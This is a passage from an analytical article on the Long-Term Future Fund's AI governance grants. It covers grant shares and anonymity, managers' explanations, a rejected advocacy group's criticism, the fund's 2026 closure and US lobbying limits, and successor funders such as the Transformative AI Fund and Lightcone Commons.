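The real figure is probably above the broad count, because governance grantees seem to have been more private than others. Many people who agreed to a public listing asked the fund to leave out their names. Across the two periods, 12 of the 31 clear governance grants (39%) are anonymous, compared with about 23% of the other listed grants. If governance grantees were also more likely to refuse any listing, governance makes up a larger share of the unpublished money than of the published money, but it is impossible to tell how much larger.

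The totals for 2023–24 are more reliable because the 128 listed grants and 13 unlisted ones add up to the 141 that the fund paid. For the earlier period, the listed and unlisted grants fall about a dozen short of the stated 327.

These uncertainties are too large to establish a trend. The narrow share of the money fell from 6.0% to 4.0%, but only because of GovAI's grant in the earlier period. Without that grant, the share rose from 2.7% to 4.0%. The narrow share by number of grants rose from 6.1% to 7.8%, but reclassifying three of the later grants would reverse that. With the unpublished grants included, the share of the money could be between 6.0% and 20.8% in the earlier period and between 4.0% and 17.6% in the later one.

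Excluding the GovAI grant, spending on governance was steady. On the narrow count, it was about $20,500 a month in the first period and $19,600 in the second. The fund's total spending fell by over a third, from about $760,000 a month to $488,000.

These two periods cover about half of the lifetime total that EA Funds reports. Shares for the earlier rounds would be even less stable because those rounds were small. The Long-Term Future Fund made 27 grants worth $1,650,795 in the round it reported in May 2021, and the Legal Priorities Project alone received 8.2% of that. Governance's share of that round depends heavily on whether the project's legal research counts as AI governance.

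### Why there were so few

A reader of the 2023–24 report noticed that the grants were "almost all technical stuff" and asked why the fund did not support more policy work. One of the managers replied in the comments that the "boring answer" was a lack of applications. The manager thought this was not clearly bad, because many excellent organisations already worked on AI policy, while only a handful did technical work, and because a job at one of the policy organisations would be better for many applicants than a grant to work alone.

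The manager added that the fund was trying to do more in governance, but that its connection with effective altruism made the grants hard to publicise. Many of the grants helped build the field of AI policy, though their descriptions did not make this clear. Managers were generally "very excited" about such work, and often tried to refer projects they could not fund to other funders.

The high proportion of anonymous governance grants suggests that publicity does cause difficulty. A manager said in the 2023 comments that most people who asked for privacy did not want their links with effective altruism and related communities to become widely known. Zhang wrote that such links had gone from a mild advantage for Sia's lobbying in 2022 to a moderate liability in 2023, although Sia disagreed.

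The point about organisations also fits the list of grants. At least fifteen grants in 2023–24 paid people to do or continue technical projects connected with MATS, but no comparable group of recipients came from a governance programme. Established policy organisations may have been hiring people from governance programmes directly, but the list does not show whether they were.

There is less evidence that referrals were frequent. Across all subjects, the fund reported referring two applications to other funders in the first period and at least two in the second. Managers may also have made informal introductions that they did not count.

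The main claim, that few people applied, cannot be checked because the fund did not publish applications by subject. In 2023–24 it accepted 19.3% of 825 applications. At that rate, eleven governance grants would have come from about 57 applications. If the managers accepted governance projects only half as often, the grants would have come from about 114. The public figures fit either case, but a small number of applications would be a sufficient explanation only in the first. After the 2022 dispute, people with policy projects also had some reason not to apply.

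## Changing priorities and the closure of the fund, 2024 to 2026

The LTFF's managers said they wanted more governance projects, but Zhang's December 2024 case for donating to the fund was mostly about technical research. He argued that early-stage safety researchers outside the AI companies often had nowhere else to apply, because Open Philanthropy's grants were usually too large for them and other programmes often closed quickly or excluded research on catastrophic risks. He thought the LTFF needed well over $1 million a year, since each million would support about ten people for a year.

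Zhang also wanted the fund to be independent of the AI companies, which paid for much of the technical safety field. Someone who hoped to work for a company might hesitate to criticise it. Most other big funders had real or apparent conflicts of interest, such as investments in AI companies or friendships with their leaders. Zhang applied this argument mainly to technical work, though it applies at least as well to governance researchers, who may propose rules that a company would have to obey. He hoped that within three to five years governments would run their own evaluations, hire their own experts and act as a check on the companies. He did not propose that the LTFF pay for policy work to help bring this about.

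### Fewer grants for beginners

Zhang expected the fund to make fewer career transition grants to beginners and more to people who were in mid-career or who already had some training and could do useful work at once. Courses from BlueDot Impact, which teaches the basics of AI safety, and research programmes such as MATS now did much of what the fund's grants to beginners had done. More than two-thirds of a typical MATS cohort then applied to the LTFF, many with competitive applications.

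In governance, this plan favoured lawyers and civil servants who wanted to move into AI over recent graduates. Several of the fund's governance grants in 2022–24 had gone to people near the start of a policy career. The alternatives Zhang named were also less useful to these people. MATS took technically qualified people, and he mentioned no similar programme for those who wanted to draft regulation, though he noted that governments were becoming more willing to hire junior staff.

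At about the same time, the fund published nine fictionalised grants based on applications it had narrowly accepted or rejected in the previous six months. Two concerned AI governance. One was $25,000 for an expert in international law to finish a book on governing catastrophic AI risks while drafting model institutions and advising international bodies. The other was $40,000 for eight months of research on how industry influence and alliances shape AI regulation. Both fictional applicants already had a record of policy research, in line with Zhang's plan.

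The list also included $105,000 for work on screening orders for synthetic DNA, by someone who had advised manufacturers and government agencies. Contact with officials evidently did not rule out an application, at least in biosecurity, where managers had said in 2022 that they were less confused about what to ask for. But the fund did not say which of the nine it would have accepted, and a reader complained about the omission.

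The LTFF's last payout report appears to be the one by Zhang and colleagues, which ends in March 2024. There is little public explanation of the fund's decisions after that spring.

### A complaint from a rejected advocacy group

The groups the fund turned down in March 2024 included the Center for AI Policy (CAIP), which lobbied the US Congress on AI safety. The fund sent CAIP a standard letter that gave no reasons. In June 2025 CAIP's director published a long criticism of the five largest institutional funders of AI safety, including the LTFF and Open Philanthropy. By then CAIP had run out of money to pay its staff and had stopped operating.

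The director had looked through the funders' staff biographies and found nobody who had worked as a grantmaker at a traditional foundation, though a few had worked for ordinary charities in other roles. He thought this mattered more in AI governance than in a field such as malaria, where a funder can see whether cases fall and learn from that. Nobody can easily tell whether a governance paper has made a catastrophe less likely, so grantmakers may not get better at choosing papers with practice. He had also estimated that US AI governance had three researchers for every advocate, and suspected that funders with research backgrounds felt more comfortable with research.

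He proposed fixing this with a written scoring guide. For five years he had helped run grant competitions for homelessness services, in which a housing programme might earn up to eight points for providing as many apartments as it had promised. Applicants knew the rules beforehand and could see their scores afterwards. He found the LTFF's scale from −5 to +5 inadequate because each manager still made a single subjective judgement and then turned it into a number.

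Several LTFF managers had explained some of their thinking to him. One, who had worked at CAIP until February 2024, considered political advocacy in general unpromising. This manager had once suggested comparing projects by "micro-dooms", each a one-in-a-million reduction in the chance of catastrophe, but had since decided that such estimates were too hard to make well. Another manager said that no functioning fund anywhere had formal criteria, and that the LTFF deliberately chose managers with different principles. The same manager worried that CAIP blurred the difference between unreliable AI and AI that might kill everyone. The director answered with three articles in which CAIP had plainly discussed the risk of extinction.

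The homelessness competitions use formal criteria, so the claim that no fund does is wrong. It is less clear that such criteria would have improved the LTFF's choices. The director argued that governance work has no measure of success comparable to counting apartments, so a scoring guide would have to rely on the managers' guesses about what helps. The guide would at least have made those guesses public and given the applicants who complained in 2022 about vague warnings and anonymous objections something definite to answer.

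The director's account confirms that in March 2024, more than a year and a half after the dispute over policy work, the LTFF could still turn down an advocacy group without telling it why. But he was an interested party, and he did not show that CAIP deserved the money. A lack of experience at traditional foundations also does not prove that any particular decision was bad.

### Why the fund closed

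The LTFF announced its closure on 11 August 2026. Its head, Caleb Parikh, explained why in *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund* (2026). He and the other managers had decided to step back, and they thought donors had trusted them personally to spend the money. EA Funds could have kept the name for a new team, but Parikh believed that the fund's record mostly reflected the judgement of particular people, and that their successors should earn their own reputation. The LTFF no longer accepts applications or donations, according to EA Funds' *The Long-Term Future Fund has closed*.

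One of Parikh's reasons was that the fund was no longer as unusual as it had been in 2017. Other grantmakers had set up large programmes for technical safety, career transitions, policy and building up the field. Less than two years earlier, Zhang had doubted that anyone would soon replace everything the LTFF did.

The change is clearest for policy organisations. In 2025 Coefficient Giving made several AI policy grants of more than $1 million, including one to GovAI. Longview Philanthropy's *Frontier AI Fund*, whose remit included advocacy and the regulation of advanced AI, supported 18 organisations between December 2024 and September 2025. Neither example shows that an individual who needed $10,000 for a policy paper could get it from another funder.

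Lobbying groups also remained short of money. Open Philanthropy rejected CAIP, explaining that it had an especially high bar for advocacy organisations without full charity status and that the field had more groups doing good work than donors could support. Longview gave CAIP a similar reason. Parikh's point is therefore stronger for policy research than for lobbying.

Parikh also thought he and his colleagues had better uses for their time. Many people in AI safety were calling for more grantmakers because they expected employees of AI companies to donate billions of dollars. Parikh thought the ability to notice important ideas that others had missed was scarcer, and he doubted that people developed it by evaluating grants full time. The LTFF had relied on part-time grantmakers who spent most of their working lives running organisations or doing research or policy work. Two former managers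 had blamed this model for some of the fund's weaknesses, and Parikh conceded that CEA benefited greatly from having dedicated staff, particularly for small grants.

### Legal limits on policy grants

The reason most relevant to governance was what Parikh called "institutional friction". Many of the grants he had been most excited about also created the most legal risk for CEA, including grants to individuals and companies and grants for work close to policy and non-partisan advocacy. Others threatened the reputation of CEA or of effective altruism. These grants took up a disproportionate amount of time, and Parikh gradually began to consider only those that CEA could easily handle.

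He did not say which rules had caused the trouble, but such grants need care under US tax law. A charity that is tax-exempt under section 501(c)(3) may not support or oppose candidates for office, and it may lobby for or against legislation only if this is not a substantial part of its activities. Many charities can instead choose a numerical limit, set at 20% of the first $500,000 they spend on their charitable work plus smaller percentages of further spending, up to a maximum of $1 million a year. Under this formula, a charity that spends $10 million could devote $650,000 to lobbying. Research that presents the evidence fairly generally does not count as lobbying, even if it favours a particular policy.

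A 501(c)(4) organisation may lobby without a fixed limit, but gifts to it are usually not tax-deductible. A charity can fund such an organisation for charitable purposes, but it must track how the organisation uses the grant, and any part meant for lobbying counts towards the charity's own limit. The law therefore leaves a charity considerable room to support policy work, but someone has to check what each grantee will do, which may take almost as long for a $20,000 grant as for a much larger one.

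Parikh was giving his own view and said other managers might disagree, although he understood that they had similar preferences. Most of the LTFF's grants had fitted comfortably within what CEA could do, and he considered CEA's caution reasonable, but he did not want to keep working within those limits. He said the unusual grants remained within the new fund's scope, and that CEA and EA Funds were working on ways to handle them more easily.

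The managers had earlier attributed the small number of governance grants to the risks of policy work and a lack of applications. Parikh also said that CEA's legal and practical limits affected which projects he was willing to consider. He did not say when this began or how many governance applications it affected, so his account cannot explain the low share of governance grants in any particular year.

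### The remaining money

The fund had about $3.7 million left when it closed, far more than during the shortage of 2023, so it did not close for lack of money. Parikh and his colleagues kept control of about $2.8 million for existing applicants and other projects within the LTFF's scope. The other $0.9 million or so went to start the Transformative AI Fund, EA Funds' replacement for the LTFF.

Most of the larger sum was to go through Lightcone Commons, a platform where several donors consider the same applications and share the cost of grants. In *Lightcone Commons* (2026), Oliver Habryka, the LTFF manager who founded the platform, listed about $2 million from the LTFF for the first round. That would leave roughly $0.8 million for grants through the LTFF's ordinary process.

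Habryka was now an LTFF manager, the head of the platform and one of the people recommending grants on it. To avoid an apparent conflict of interest, Lightcone waived its usual 5% fee, worth about $100,000 on a $2 million contribution. A reader of Parikh's announcement welcomed this but said the bigger problem was that, in such a small field, the people choosing grants would often be friends or former colleagues of the recipients. Policy specialists without such connections have the most to lose, and disclosure alone would not help them much.

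### Where governance applicants can go now

The Transformative AI Fund is the closest replacement for the LTFF. The EA Forum's *Transformative AI Fund* (2026) lists AI governance alongside technical safety as a focus, including "post-AGI governance", meaning how societies should be run once AI can do most of what people can. EA Funds' *Transformative AI Fund* lists policy analysis and advocacy among the kinds of work the fund supports. The fund accepts applications at any time and usually makes grants of $10,000 to $150,000, which rarely exceed $300,000. A governance researcher who would once have asked the LTFF for a few months' salary can apply to the new fund in much the same way.

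Its full-time head, Lowe Lundin, previously led AI grantmaking at another foundation. Loïc Watine, appointed director of EA Funds in January 2026, had been chief research and policy officer at Innovations for Poverty Action, a global poverty research organisation, where he led teams whose work included grantmaking. His appointment partly answers the complaint that AI safety funders had no experience outside effective altruism, although his background is not in AI policy.

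The new fund also plans quarterly reports that break down its spending by cause, including grants too sensitive to list individually. It promised the first report by the end of 2026. The reports would let donors see how much goes to governance without tallying grant descriptions.

Advocacy groups may do better at Lightcone Commons, which accepts applications from individuals, companies and 501(c)(4) organisations. Evaluators rank the projects they would fund, and donors decide which evaluators to follow or choose projects themselves. If one donor would give a lobbying group up to $100,000 and another up to $150,000, they split the first $100,000 in proportion to their total budgets, and the second donor pays the remaining $50,000. Some donors can make only charitable grants, so lobbying groups need support from the others.

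No evaluator or donor on the platform can block a grant that another donor wants to make. At the LTFF, one manager's strongly negative score or an outside expert's doubts could stop a policy application from being funded. Lightcone's method removes this obstacle, but it also removes a protection against the kind of harm Bergal feared, since one donor can fund a project that everyone else considers dangerous. However, Habryka reserved the right to refuse individual grants that pass through Lightcone's own nonprofit or company.

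A policy group still has to persuade someone on the platform to support it. The seven evaluators confirmed at the platform's launch included Parikh and Habryka. In 2022, Habryka had called himself probably the LTFF's biggest sceptic of policy work. He did not describe any of the seven as a policy specialist, but he hoped to recruit Eric Neyman, who looks for giving opportunities in policy and advocacy.

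Habryka expected donors to give $15 million to $25 million in the first round. Even the lower figure is more than the LTFF paid out in the sixteen months from January 2022 to April 2023. Lightcone was due to announce its recommendations by about 23 October 2026 but does not appear to have published a list of grants by early December. Projects that missed the August deadline can expect an answer around January 2027.
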